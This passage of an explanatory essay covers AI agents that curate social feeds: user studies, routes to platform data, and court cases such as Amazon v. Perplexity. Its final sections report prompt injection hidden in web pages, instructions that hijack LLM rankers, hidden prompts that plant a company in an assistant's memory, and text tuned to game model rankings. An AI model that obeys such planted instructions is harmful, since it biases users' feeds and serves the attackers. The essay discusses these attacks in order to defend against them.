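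Ratings of individual posts show the size of the improvement more clearly. Interviewees liked 56% of the posts in their new feed and 50% in their first, while the share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. That is about one more good post and one fewer bad post in every twenty. Interviewees also rated their original feeds lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suspect that the interview made them more demanding, although seeing a better feed alongside the original may have contributed.

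Nearly three in ten interviewees preferred what they had written unaided. Some found the interview feed repetitive. Others, including a Star Wars fan whose original feed had more Star Wars in it, found that it had lost what they cared about most. Each extra requirement reduces the weight of the main one, and a very specific request may match almost nothing in a collection of 20,000 posts.

This problem was worse in an earlier study with 102 people, in which 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% their own. One participant asked for positive posts about life and learning but got a specification focused on high fashion. The researchers then added the importance ratings and told the interviewer not to narrow the feed too far. The two studies also differed in other ways, so these changes may not fully explain the better result, but an interviewer clearly has to avoid making the feed too specific.

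The larger study is good evidence that asking users questions improves their first feed. But it measured satisfaction only within a single session, so it provides little evidence about whether people would still like that feed a month later. Participants could probably also guess which feed came from the interview, and may have favoured it because they had put more work into it.

### Asking during scrolling

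Compass, the YouTube Shorts extension built by Barua and colleagues, prompts users about videos as they appear, whereas in an interview they have to imagine posts they haven't seen. If a user watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create a rule against such clips. When it can't determine whether a video fits an existing preference, it prompts the user and revises the preference's written definition based on the answer. For instance, if a user who wanted scientific facts said yes to a video about human culture, Compass would widen the definition. It also periodically summarises what the user has been watching and suggests new preferences.

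In the ten-day field study, participants completed up to five half-hour sessions on desktop computers. Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, mostly without leaving the feed. The seven people in the comparison group, whose version didn't ask these questions, made one refinement in total.

Compass users spent 58.7% of their watch time on wanted videos, against 21.0% in the comparison group, but the questions Compass asked during scrolling probably weren't the main reason. Its background steering of YouTube's recommendations ran about 21 times per person, while the comparison group's ran about six times because users had to restart it by hand. If the answers had been improving the feed, the share of wanted videos should have risen as answers accumulated, but it was high in the first session and then stayed level. Barua and colleagues also attribute much of Compass's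 advantage to the automatic steering.

Compass users felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They also gave higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and for time well spent, but neither difference was significant. Videos they had asked to avoid made up 6.5% of what they watched, compared with 19.0% in the other group, and 6.9% of watch time, compared with 16.7%, but these differences weren't significant either. A study with 15 participants can miss quite large effects, so these results don't show that Compass failed on those measures. The study is inconclusive on time well spent, which is probably the closest of these measures to a reflective preference.

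Barua and colleagues also noticed that asking people about the video on screen keeps their attention on that video. Participants mostly wrote preferences about subjects, such as soccer or cooking, and rarely about habits, such as compulsive use.

### Tastes that users can't describe

Better questions help only if users' answers are worth following, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are. One commenter on lsusr's post pointed out that people often don't know what they want until they see it. A recommender that learns from clicks can detect that someone enjoys videos of watch repair, while a feed built only on requests wouldn't show them until that person thought to ask.

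The usual reply is to combine requests with behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, start from the observation that users will put only a small part of their preferences into words, so a system has to infer the rest. They add one term to the kind of weighted sum that platforms already use:

score = usual score + (weight × predicted fit with the user's request)

Suppose a user has asked for less politics, and a political clip has a usual score of 0.9 and a fit with the request of 0.1, while a gardening video has scores of 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on fit, the gardening video ranks first, by 1.4 to 1.0. With a weight of 0.25, the political clip ranks first, by 0.925 to 0.725. They tie at a weight of 0.5, and below that the request changes the scores but not the order. Whoever sets the weight decides how much the request counts, and Carroll and colleagues say the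 platform could set it or let the user do so. A request such as "never show me war films" would be safer as a filter, because a high enough usual score can outweigh any finite penalty.

Carroll and colleagues used a language model to judge how well films fitted a large set of simulated requests, then trained a faster model to imitate those judgements. This avoids running the language model on every item for each request. The faster model can search the whole catalogue, so a request can bring in items the usual recommender would not have selected.

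Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films, tried the method. Each person searched for films for eight minutes using ordinary genre and decade filters, and for eight minutes using the filters plus written requests. Average satisfaction was 5.7 out of 7 with requests and 4.9 without. The share of suggestions that people had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. One participant asked for older films they would like and got several they had never heard of. Another kept her request vague because she didn't want to get exactly what she asked for.

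So a request can lead to a new taste without naming one. However, the participants were film enthusiasts, and a library of well-known films is easier to search than a day's social posts. Carroll and colleagues also say that their method didn't reduce engagement, but they measured engagement by the share of films people marked as interesting, which was 16% with requests and 14% without. This is weak evidence of how the method would affect the time people spend on a platform.

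The objection also assumes that people already have preferences before anyone asks about them. Popowski's participants often copied the interviewer's suggested answers into their own replies, and the researchers conclude that people partly construct their preferences during the conversation. This makes the interviewer both more helpful and more influential. If it offers "calm" and "urgent" as possible tones for a news feed, some people who had never thought about tone will choose one.

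### Requests for partisan reassurance

People may also ask for a feed that confirms their views. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preferences removed tweets from the other political side but kept tweets attacking it. A curation agent could make such a feed easier to get. Someone convinced that the other party is corrupt can ask for examples, get plenty, and never think to ask about corruption in their own.

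*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports more encouraging results from 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant chose one of three fictional young people (a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a conservative) and arranged a news feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts. These feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as evenly as a feed that ranked the same posts by engagement, and they placed more trustworthy sources near the top. Kim and colleagues conclude that following stated preferences need not lead to echo chambers.

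This is weak evidence about what people would ask for in their own feeds. The participants were choosing for someone else and explaining their choices aloud to a researcher, which probably encouraged fairness. The researchers had also deliberately included posts from both sides. A participant playing the conservative or the activist could balance the feed without giving up anything they personally enjoyed.

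In Milli's Twitter audit, participants judged tweets one at a time for their own feeds, while Kim's participants judged a feed as a whole. The difference matters because a person can sincerely want to hear from both sides and still say no to nearly every post from the side they disagree with. An agent would do better to follow the general wish, but several current designs can't. Popowski's system scores each post separately, so it can't keep a balance across a feed, and Carroll and colleagues leave requests such as "half of this and half of that" to future work.

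Even an agent that could follow a request for balance would need the user to make one. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the software could propose more informative or less hostile options, or at least make users consider what they are leaving out. Users could decline, and a company that insisted would be replacing their goals with its own.

### Going back to what one meant to avoid

Kim and colleagues drew their participants from a larger group who first took a survey. In the survey, people had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers looked for people who engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of post at most one coin. Of the 38 eligible people, all but four showed this gap.

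The test sets a low bar, since a single reaction to a conspiracy theory could be enough, and giving coins to a fact-checker costs nothing. But it illustrates the problem for a feed that follows requests. A user may ask for science reporting and then miss the gossip. If the agent won't show any, the user can find it on TikTok instead.

It's also possible that the request was the mistake. The two-selves model defines the deliberate self as right, but people can deliberate badly. Someone planning a feed may cut everything frivolous, then find the result so serious a few days later that they don't want to open it. An agent that treated every lapse as weakness would then be enforcing a bad plan.

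Periodic reflection is one way to tell a lapse from a change of mind. If a user has watched a dozen celebrity videos since asking for none, the agent can ask whether the rule still stands instead of ignoring the behaviour or quietly adapting to it. Some change is likely, as one of Kim's participants remarked that people may feel liberal one day and something else another. Requests can also expire. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Meta's social app Threads that lets people ask for more or less of a subject for seven days. This limit stops old requests from distorting the feed for long, but people with lasting preferences have to keep repeating them.

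People can also set goals before temptation arises. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a user who wants no political content after 8 p.m. Popowski and colleagues imagine people making separate feeds for purposes such as learning, keeping up with friends and relaxing, and choosing which to open. A person could then keep silly videos in one feed and out of the others, but could still open that feed every time.

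An advance rule is only useful if it's a little harder to break than to keep. If a user can delete the 8 p.m. rule with one sentence at 11 p.m., they can easily undo it on impulse. A designer could make such changes take effect the next morning. That would give the rule some force while leaving the user in charge, but it could infuriate someone who wants to follow election results that night.

### Who does the work

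All of these remedies need somebody to answer questions, review rules and notice when a feed has gone wrong. In Popowski's study, participants found the interview no harder and slightly less frustrating than writing a fuller description alone. But they were paid $11 for about 40 minutes, which gave them more reason to be patient than people have when they open an app in a spare moment.

Most people don't do this work when it is optional, as with the controls that platforms already offer. In the Compass study, where participants received $80, those without prompts restarted the steering fewer than twice each on average, even though their feeds contained much less of what they wanted. One of them called the settings page "out of sight, out of mind". But Compass users pressed YouTube's like and dislike buttons more often than the comparison group, perhaps because this could produce a visible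 suggestion. People may put in more effort when they can see that it works.

Many users could instead borrow a feed that someone else has already built, which is much easier than an interview but gives them another person's idea of a good feed. Barua and colleagues cite research showing that only a small fraction of people on platforms with custom feeds ever build one, while Popowski and colleagues report that some of Bluesky's custom feeds have tens of thousands of users. On Threads, users can repost another person's public request to apply it to their own feed. Wang and colleagues' study of later app use included 47,412 people who had reposted a request, more than the 40,376 who had written a public one or the 43,608 who had made a private one.

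Everyone else gets the default, and even careful users rely on defaults for whatever they didn't mention. A company that offers a curation agent must decide how much variety to include, whether to show politics to users who didn't mention it, and which answers the interviewer suggests first. Kim's study shows why the company can't leave all these choices to users. Two participants wanted to build trustworthy feeds but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, and they ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement-based system would.

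An agent could save people effort by inferring their goals from what they do, but this risks rebuilding the feed it was meant to replace, as Kleinberg and colleagues warned. One of Kim's participants liked a single conspiracy theory post and then saw many more. In *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026), 21 people with depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder described struggling to connect what they did on social media with what their feeds then showed them. When the researchers asked them to design something better, they wanted ways to explain the intentions behind their actions.

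Compass's suggestions are a partial solution. The software uses behaviour to guess what someone wants, such as "this person may want fewer video games", but the user has to accept the guess before it becomes a rule. This helps people who can't think what to ask for, while leaving the decision to them. The approval step would offer less protection if people accepted suggestions automatically, or if the agent began acting on high-confidence guesses without asking. Dear Algo can already combine stated requests and inferred preferences in one plan for the feed, and Wang and colleagues warn that storing either kind could amplify an unwanted feedback loop.

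A lot also depends on how the company judges the system's inferences. Wang and colleagues found that people used Threads 4% to 9% more in the week after making or adopting a request than in the week before. The study had no comparison group, and people may make requests when they are already becoming more active. Even if the requests did cause the increase, that would not show that people got what they asked for. If Meta tuned the inferences to increase app use, it would be optimising for engagement again, with the requests as one more input. Wang and colleagues propose that future randomised tests use whether requests are fulfilled as the main outcome and app use as a secondary one.

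## Getting access to the posts and articles

Much of what people look at online is on platforms that restrict outside software. A user might ask an agent for "my cousins' photographs and nothing political", but if the cousins post on Instagram, an agent that can't read Instagram can't find the photographs. Developers have several ways to get content from these platforms, but each misses some of it.

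| Route | What it reaches | What it misses | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS and the open web | Blogs, news sites, podcasts, many newsletters | Most social posts; articles behind a paywall | Each publisher, for its own site |
| AT Protocol | Public posts, likes and follows on Bluesky and related apps | Private messages; people who don't use these apps | Bluesky, but only partly |
| Official platform interfaces | Whatever the platform agrees to supply | Usually friends' posts and the platform's recommendations | The platform, by changing its prices or terms |
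| Browser extensions | Whatever a web page has loaded, including friends' posts | Mobile apps; posts the platform didn't load | The platform or the browser's extension store |
| Agents in the user's logged-in account | Almost anything the user can open, including private groups | Anything there isn't time to open, especially video | The platform, by blocking the software or banning the user |

RSS is the oldest of these routes and the least disputed. A website publishes a file that lists its newest items, with links and some or all of the text, and any program can fetch it. Most blogging software produces the file automatically, so a startup that curates blogs can begin without negotiating with anyone. YouTube publishes an RSS file for each channel, but it contains titles and descriptions, not transcripts, so an agent can find new videos but gets little information about their content. Facebook,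 Instagram and X have no equivalent.

Official interfaces let approved software request data from a platform. Apps such as Tweetbot and Apollo used them to show Twitter and Reddit in their own way. Twitter cut off such apps in January 2023. A few months later Reddit announced charges that Apollo's developer estimated at $20 million a year, and Apollo closed. Facebook had stopped letting most outside apps read a user's news feed in 2015. YouTube still lets software search for videos and read a user's subscriptions, but it doesn't supply the recommendations on the home page. A company that builds on one of these interfaces can lose its product if the platform changes its access rules or prices.

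### How a custom feed works on the AT Protocol

Bluesky is different because the AT Protocol divides the work of a social network among separate services. A third-party feed reaches a reader as follows:

1. Someone writes a post, and the app saves it in that person's repository, a public collection of their posts, likes and follows. The repository sits on a server run by Bluesky, another company or the user.
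2. A service called a relay gathers changes from all these servers and publishes them as one continuous stream, which anyone can read.
3. The feed's developer runs a program that reads the stream and saves posts that might suit the feed. A curation agent's language model can score the posts at this stage.
4. The developer publishes a short record that gives the feed's name and identifies the program behind it, so that people can find the feed and add it to their app.
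5. When a reader opens the feed, Bluesky's server sends the program a request, with a signed token that identifies the reader.
6. The program replies with a "skeleton", an ordered list of post addresses without any text or pictures.
7. Bluesky's server looks up those posts, leaves out any it has taken down or whose authors the reader has blocked, adds the text, images and like counts, and sends the result to the app.

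The reader waits during the last three steps, so a slow model has to score posts beforehand, as Bonsai does. In return, the developer doesn't have to build an app or store pictures, and the feed works on phones as well as computers. Attie, an app that turns written requests into custom feeds, relies on the same openness.

Bluesky could stop showing a particular feed in its own app, where most people would look for it. Cutting developers off from the posts would be harder, because other people can run relays and collect posts directly from users' servers. The drawback of this openness is that everything in a repository is public. The protocol was designed for public posts, so Bluesky sends private messages outside it, and a custom feed can't read them.

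### Working inside the user's browser

A browser extension changes a page after the platform has sent it to the user's computer, so it can read friends' posts that no official interface supplies. It works with the posts the platform has already chosen. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the rankers in that experiment received at most a few hundred posts and had half a second to process them. Extensions also tend to break when a platform changes its page code.

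An agent that operates the user's account can see more, because it clicks and scrolls as a person would. It can open a cousin's profile, check a private group or run a search. This is slow, since a model may have to interpret every screen, and short video is again the worst case. The user must also trust the agent with an account that may hold years of messages. But for Instagram, where no official interface provides friends' posts, it may be the only way to get most of what a user wants.

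### The middleware proposal

Every way of getting posts from the big platforms therefore depends on the platform tolerating it. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed changing this through middleware, third-party software that filters or ranks a platform's content for the user. Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel made the case to a wider audience in *How to Save Democracy from Technology* (2021). Under their proposal, Facebook would still store posts and connect friends, but users could choose another company or a non-profit to decide what they saw. Governments might have to require platforms to cooperate.

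Fukuyama and colleagues were mainly worried about political power. A company that controls what hundreds of millions of people see could influence an election, and they did not want to leave that power with the company's owners or transfer it to a government. They doubted that breaking up Facebook would help for long, because one of the successors would probably grow and dominate again. Middleware would divide up control of the feed without breaking up the network.

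The middleware proposal came before language models could follow detailed requests, so users would have picked from a menu of filters designed by other people. A curation agent is a form of middleware that lets users write the instructions themselves. This makes the idea more attractive, but it doesn't remove the objections that Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law at Stanford, set out in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). Keller was sympathetic to middleware and wanted its supporters to solve these problems.

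The hardest access problem concerns friends' data. Suppose Ben posts about an illness for his friends only, and one of them, Ann, has given a middleware company access to her feed. Ben never agreed to share his post with that company. If the company needs permission from everyone Ann follows, much of her feed will be missing. If it doesn't, platforms would be repeating the arrangement behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used it. Running the model on Ann's device would help a great deal, because Ben's post would go no further than he intended, but it would restrict Ann to models small enough to run there.

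Moderation is a second difficulty, since somebody has to remove threats, fraud and images of child abuse. If each middleware company did this alone, each would need reviewers who understood dozens of languages, which small companies couldn't afford. If the platform kept the job, it would keep some of its power. Bluesky has settled for platform moderation, in which the company enforces its basic rules and custom feeds rank what is left. Language models have made it cheaper to sort posts in many languages, so moderation by middleware companies is more practical than it was in 2021, but somebody still has to hear appeals and take legal responsibility.

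It is also unclear who would pay. The platform would still pay to store everyone's videos but would lose control over the ranking that keeps people looking at advertisements. Fukuyama's group suggested that platforms and middleware companies could share revenue. A platform would accept that more readily if the middleware left its advertisements in place, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did in its experiment, but many users would want an agent to remove them.

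### A tool that emptied the Facebook feed

Without a law that requires platforms to cooperate, a developer risks a lawsuit. Louis Barclay, a British developer, made an extension called Unfollow Everything, which emptied a user's Facebook feed by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages. In 2021 Facebook sent Barclay a cease-and-desist letter and banned the developer from the site for life (Fortune, 2024). Barclay took the tool down.

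Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a similar extension and tried to get a court's approval first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarises the suit, which the institute filed for him in May 2024. The suit relied mainly on Section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 is best known for protecting platforms from liability for what their users post, but this part protects people who supply the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. Three civil-liberties groups supported Zuckerman in EFF, ACLU and CDT's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), which argues that Congress meant to give immunity to tools that put users in control.

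The court didn't decide that question. It dismissed the case in November 2024 because Zuckerman hadn't yet built the extension, so the court couldn't tell how it would interact with Facebook. Zuckerman was free to sue again, but the Knight Institute now lists the case as concluded. Coding agents have since made prototypes much cheaper to build, so a future plaintiff should find this obstacle easier to overcome.

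Even a complete victory for Zuckerman might have left Facebook free to block the tool by technical means, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds*. The statute's wording could also cause trouble for curation agents, because it covers restricting access to material. Hiding posts fairly clearly counts as that, but reordering a feed or adding articles from elsewhere fits less well.

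### Amazon v. Perplexity

Developers also have to worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. The leading case involved Power Ventures, which ran a forerunner of the curation agent. Its site gathered a user's contacts from several social networks on one page, and it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found the company liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The law firm Jones Day explains in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) that people took the case to mean a platform can shut out a third party even when users have willingly shared their passwords.

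Amazon relied on the same law when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and Perplexity had chosen not to label the assistant's visits. Labels would have let Amazon block them. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant away from Amazon customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August.

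The appeal depended on which computers communicate with Amazon's. Judge Milan Smith explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's machine contacts Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity probably wasn't accessing it at all. It distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because that decision had assumed access without discussing it. Smith also warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping the assistant.

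This is encouraging for agents that run on the user's computer, but less so for a company whose servers would log in to Instagram to prepare a morning digest. The law firm Cooley, in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), advises that agents carry more risk if they don't use the user's computer as a relay. An extension that only reorders posts already on the screen is probably safer. In 2022 a district court declined to find that the data company BrandTotal had broken the CFAA with an extension that recorded what Facebook sent to users as they browsed normally. Compass, the YouTube Shorts extension, goes further by running searches and liking videos in a background tab.

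The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, so the case continues, and it covers only the CFAA and a similar California law. According to the opinion, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley expects website owners to turn to contract and tort claims. A social platform could also suspend the user's account, and the risk of losing years of photographs might deter people more than any lawsuit against an AI company.

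A social platform might also have a better case than Amazon did. Amazon argued that the assistant might fail to find customers the best price or product, which the court thought was weak evidence of harm. The accounts in that dispute held customers' own shopping records, but a Facebook feed contains other people's posts, some shared only with friends. Meta could therefore make an argument that the Ninth Circuit had no reason to consider, that an agent which sends screenshots to a company's servers harms people who never chose to use it.

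Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The Knight Institute had filed a brief opposing Amazon's interpretation of the law. In its statement *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the institute's lawyer Jake Karr called the August ruling a win for user control and for independent research on platforms.

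### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

European law has so far done more to change the platforms' own feeds than to let other companies replace them. Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large platforms must offer at least one version of their recommender system that doesn't use profiling (automated analysis of a person's behaviour and characteristics). This version is often a chronological feed. Article 27(3) requires platforms with several ranking options to let users switch between them easily and at any time.

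Meta offered such a feed on Facebook and Instagram, but it was hard to find. The apps also returned to the profiled feed at the start of every session and when users moved between sections (Matteo Fabbri, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had broken both articles. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep a user's choice after they closed the app, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay.

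Meta had told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months. It introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the order, though some users had to wait longer. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) then upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, because the lower limit gave a company of Meta's size too little reason to comply. Meta no longer disputed in the appeal that it had broken the DSA, though it still planned to dispute this in separate proceedings. Fabbri reports that Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order protects only users in the Netherlands, and the European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against the largest platforms, has not officially said what Article 27(3) requires.

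A lasting chronological feed could help curation agents, although this benefit didn't come up in the case. An extension could scroll back through what the user's friends have posted and apply the user's own rules, instead of choosing among posts that Meta's ranking has already selected. The interface might be poorer, since Bits of Freedom complained that Meta's non-profiled version lacked important functions. The appeal court didn't rule on that complaint because the group hadn't attached a claim to it.

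The European Commission has also begun to object to engagement ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July 2026), it criticised Meta's highly personalised recommender, infinite scroll and autoplay. It wants Meta to make the recommender less engagement-oriented. A separate preliminary finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerns the feed's "rabbit hole" effect. Both companies can contest these findings. If the Commission confirms them, platforms may have to change how they rank posts, but they will still do the ranking.

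### Duties to share data

Another European law, the Digital Markets Act, comes closer to what a curation agent needs. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission has designated, including Meta, TikTok's owner ByteDance and YouTube's owner Alphabet. Article 7 obliges gatekeepers' messaging services, such as WhatsApp, to exchange messages with rival services on request. It doesn't cover posts on social networks such as Instagram, and extending it to them would take new legislation.

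Article 6(9) gives users free, continuous and real-time access to the data they provide or generate on a gatekeeper's service, and lets them authorise a third party to receive it. An agent could use this to learn someone's tastes from years of likes and follows, without interviewing them. But the duty covers data from the user's own activity, so it seems unlikely to give the agent other people's new posts, such as a cousin's photograph.

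Utah has the most ambitious American law of this kind. Its Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 with a start date of 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let users take their data to another service, including their posts and their connections to other people. Many platforms already let users download their data, but the Act also requires companies to provide an interface, based on an open protocol, through which services can keep sharing data with the user's permission. This would make it easier to leave Facebook for a service with a better feed, but it would do less for someone who wants to read Facebook through an agent, since that person mainly needs other people's posts.

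American platforms may also have a constitutional defence against rules about their feeds. California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for children and is not a portability law, but Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) argues that applying those restrictions to its services violates its First Amendment rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected expression, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Engagement-optimised feeds may be close to this type. A court could also treat a duty to share data with a competitor differently from a duty to change one's own feed, and uphold only one of them.

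### Friends who stay where they are

An agent with full access to Bluesky can still choose only from what people post there. If someone follows 200 friends on Instagram and only eight of them are on Bluesky, the agent has no posts from the other 192 to show. A service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join it, which economists call a network effect. People therefore tend to stay on a platform because their friends do, even if many dislike the feed.

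Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured how strong this pull can be in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), a study of more than 1,000 American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Many of the students would have preferred that these products not exist, but used them because being the only one to leave was worse.

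A startup that offers a better feed on a new network has to overcome this pull, and improving its model won't help much. Many people left Twitter in late 2022 for Mastodon, a decentralised network without engagement ranking, and many of them soon stopped using it. One reason was that their friends weren't there. Another was that they had to find and follow enough accounts to make the feed worth reading, which a curation agent could have done for them.

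Creators have another reason to stay, because YouTube pays them a share of its advertising revenue. A video maker who moved to an open network would give up that income as well as the audience. Agents that read the existing platforms don't require anyone to move. This makes access to those platforms valuable, so their owners are unlikely to give it away.

### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Blogs and newspapers have weaker network effects, since a reader can follow a link to any site, but access to them is getting harder. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, which collect web pages automatically, to stay away, though a crawler can ignore the request. By the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. In July 2025 Cloudflare,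 which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started a trial that let publishers charge for each page a crawler fetched.

Publishers mostly object to companies that train models on their articles or summarise them so thoroughly that nobody visits the site. A curation agent that sends readers to the original article does neither. OpenAI, for example, uses one name for the crawler that collects training data and another for visits made at a user's request, so a publisher can allow the visits and block the crawler. But a site that blocks everything labelled as AI will also block an agent that would bring it readers. Some small bloggers may do this without thinking about it, because it was the default when they signed up.

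An agent could instead visit without identifying itself, as Perplexity's assistant did on Amazon. That lets it keep reading pages in the short run, but gives publishers a reason to treat every unfamiliar visitor as a threat and put more of their work behind a login.

Paying for access would be more stable, but it suits curation badly because an agent reads far more than it recommends. If each page cost one cent, reading 500 articles to find ten good ones would cost one reader $5 a day. A company with a million readers could fetch each article once and share the cost among them. Charging crawlers could therefore favour the large central indexes that Lazar and colleagues hoped to avoid, and make it harder for individuals to run their own agents.

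## Manipulation, bias and error in the model's choices

Publishers that give curation agents access to their articles have a reason to write for them. If an agent reads 500 articles and recommends ten, a publisher's traffic depends on how the agent's model responds to the text, which the publisher controls. Some publishers will try prompt injection, hiding instructions to the model in their articles. Others will write ordinary prose in whatever style the model rates highly, which is harder to stop because there is no clear line between doing this and writing well.

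### Instructions hidden in web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for phrases typical of prompt injection and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Two smaller sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which 1,521 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for example by demanding citations or favourable reviews. Many of the rest were meant to disrupt AI systems or keep them from reusing the content. Human visitors can't see most of the injections.

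The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses new ones. A similar search by Google found mostly pranks and crude experiments, though attempts at theft or sabotage rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither study provides much evidence about social media, which Google's archive mostly leaves out.

Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. Small open models followed the injection in 4.2% of trials and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% when the page arrived as plain text and 1.1% when it arrived as HTML, whose code can reveal that a passage is hidden. A curation agent on a tight budget would tend to use small models and plain text because both are cheap, which would leave it most exposed to injections.

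Instructions written specifically for a ranking model can do much more damage. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, took passages that a model had judged less relevant than others and added an instruction to choose them. In comparisons of two passages, GPT-4.1-mini switched to the altered passage in 99% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in every case. The blog-ranking system described earlier also compares articles in pairs. Yin and colleagues didn't test models that score each item alone, as Bonsai's does.

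The researchers also added instructions to every irrelevant passage among 100 search results. On a scale where 1 means the top ten results are ideally ranked, Llama's score fell from 0.73 to 0.07 in the worst case, far below the 0.51 that simple keyword matching scored without a language model.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and no real feed would have an injection in every irrelevant item. Still, the test suggests that success rates on the open web are low partly because the attacks are crude. Better models may not solve the problem by themselves, because larger ones were generally easier to hijack. Two older Flan-T5 models, which process the whole input before a separate component writes the answer, hardly changed their rankings. The larger one scored 0.69 without an attack, close to Llama's 0.73, so a resistant model can still rank well. But it might struggle with a long and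 subtle description of a user's tastes.

Manipulation can also target a curation agent's record of its user. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found about 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were all real businesses, and free software makes such buttons easy to add. Microsoft didn't measure how often the prompts worked, and says that several previously reported behaviours no longer occur in its own assistant. If such a prompt worked on a curation agent, one click could bias the feed for months, whereas an injection in an article might affect only that day's selection. An agent could reduce the risk by asking the user to confirm every new preference, as Compass does with its suggestions.

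Developers also filter out known attack patterns and try to keep users' instructions separate from outside text. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that defending against these attacks takes ongoing work. Limiting what the model can do is therefore a sensible precaution. A successful attack on a model that can only score articles puts a bad article in the feed, but the attack could do far more harm if the model also controls the user's Instagram account.

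### Ordinary text tuned for the model

Seeking visibility isn't wrong in itself, and many changes that appeal to a language model, such as a clear summary, also help human readers. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes judging such changes by whether they are truthful, preserve the meaning, are disclosed and contain no hidden instructions. A text can pass an automated check for harmful content and still be an advertisement. *SCI-Defense* (2026) gives the example of a garden hose that rose from tenth place to first when its seller's text, instead of describing the hose, argued for choosing it.

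The most up-to-date test used real web pages and recent models. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product, with the same specifications and almost identical prices. One version kept its original description and reviews, which software had generated from templates. Each of the other five had its text rewritten by a different optimisation method. The most successful method, CORE, repeatedly revises the text according to how a model ranks it. If the model chose at random, each version would come first 17% of the time.

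| Model | CORE version came first | Its average place out of six | Original came first | Its average place out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6), reading live pages | 76.3% | 1.7 | 2.5% | 5.3 |
| Grok, reading live pages | 67.5% | 2.2 | 0% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.6, reading live pages | 66.3% | 2.0 | 10.0% | 4.9 |
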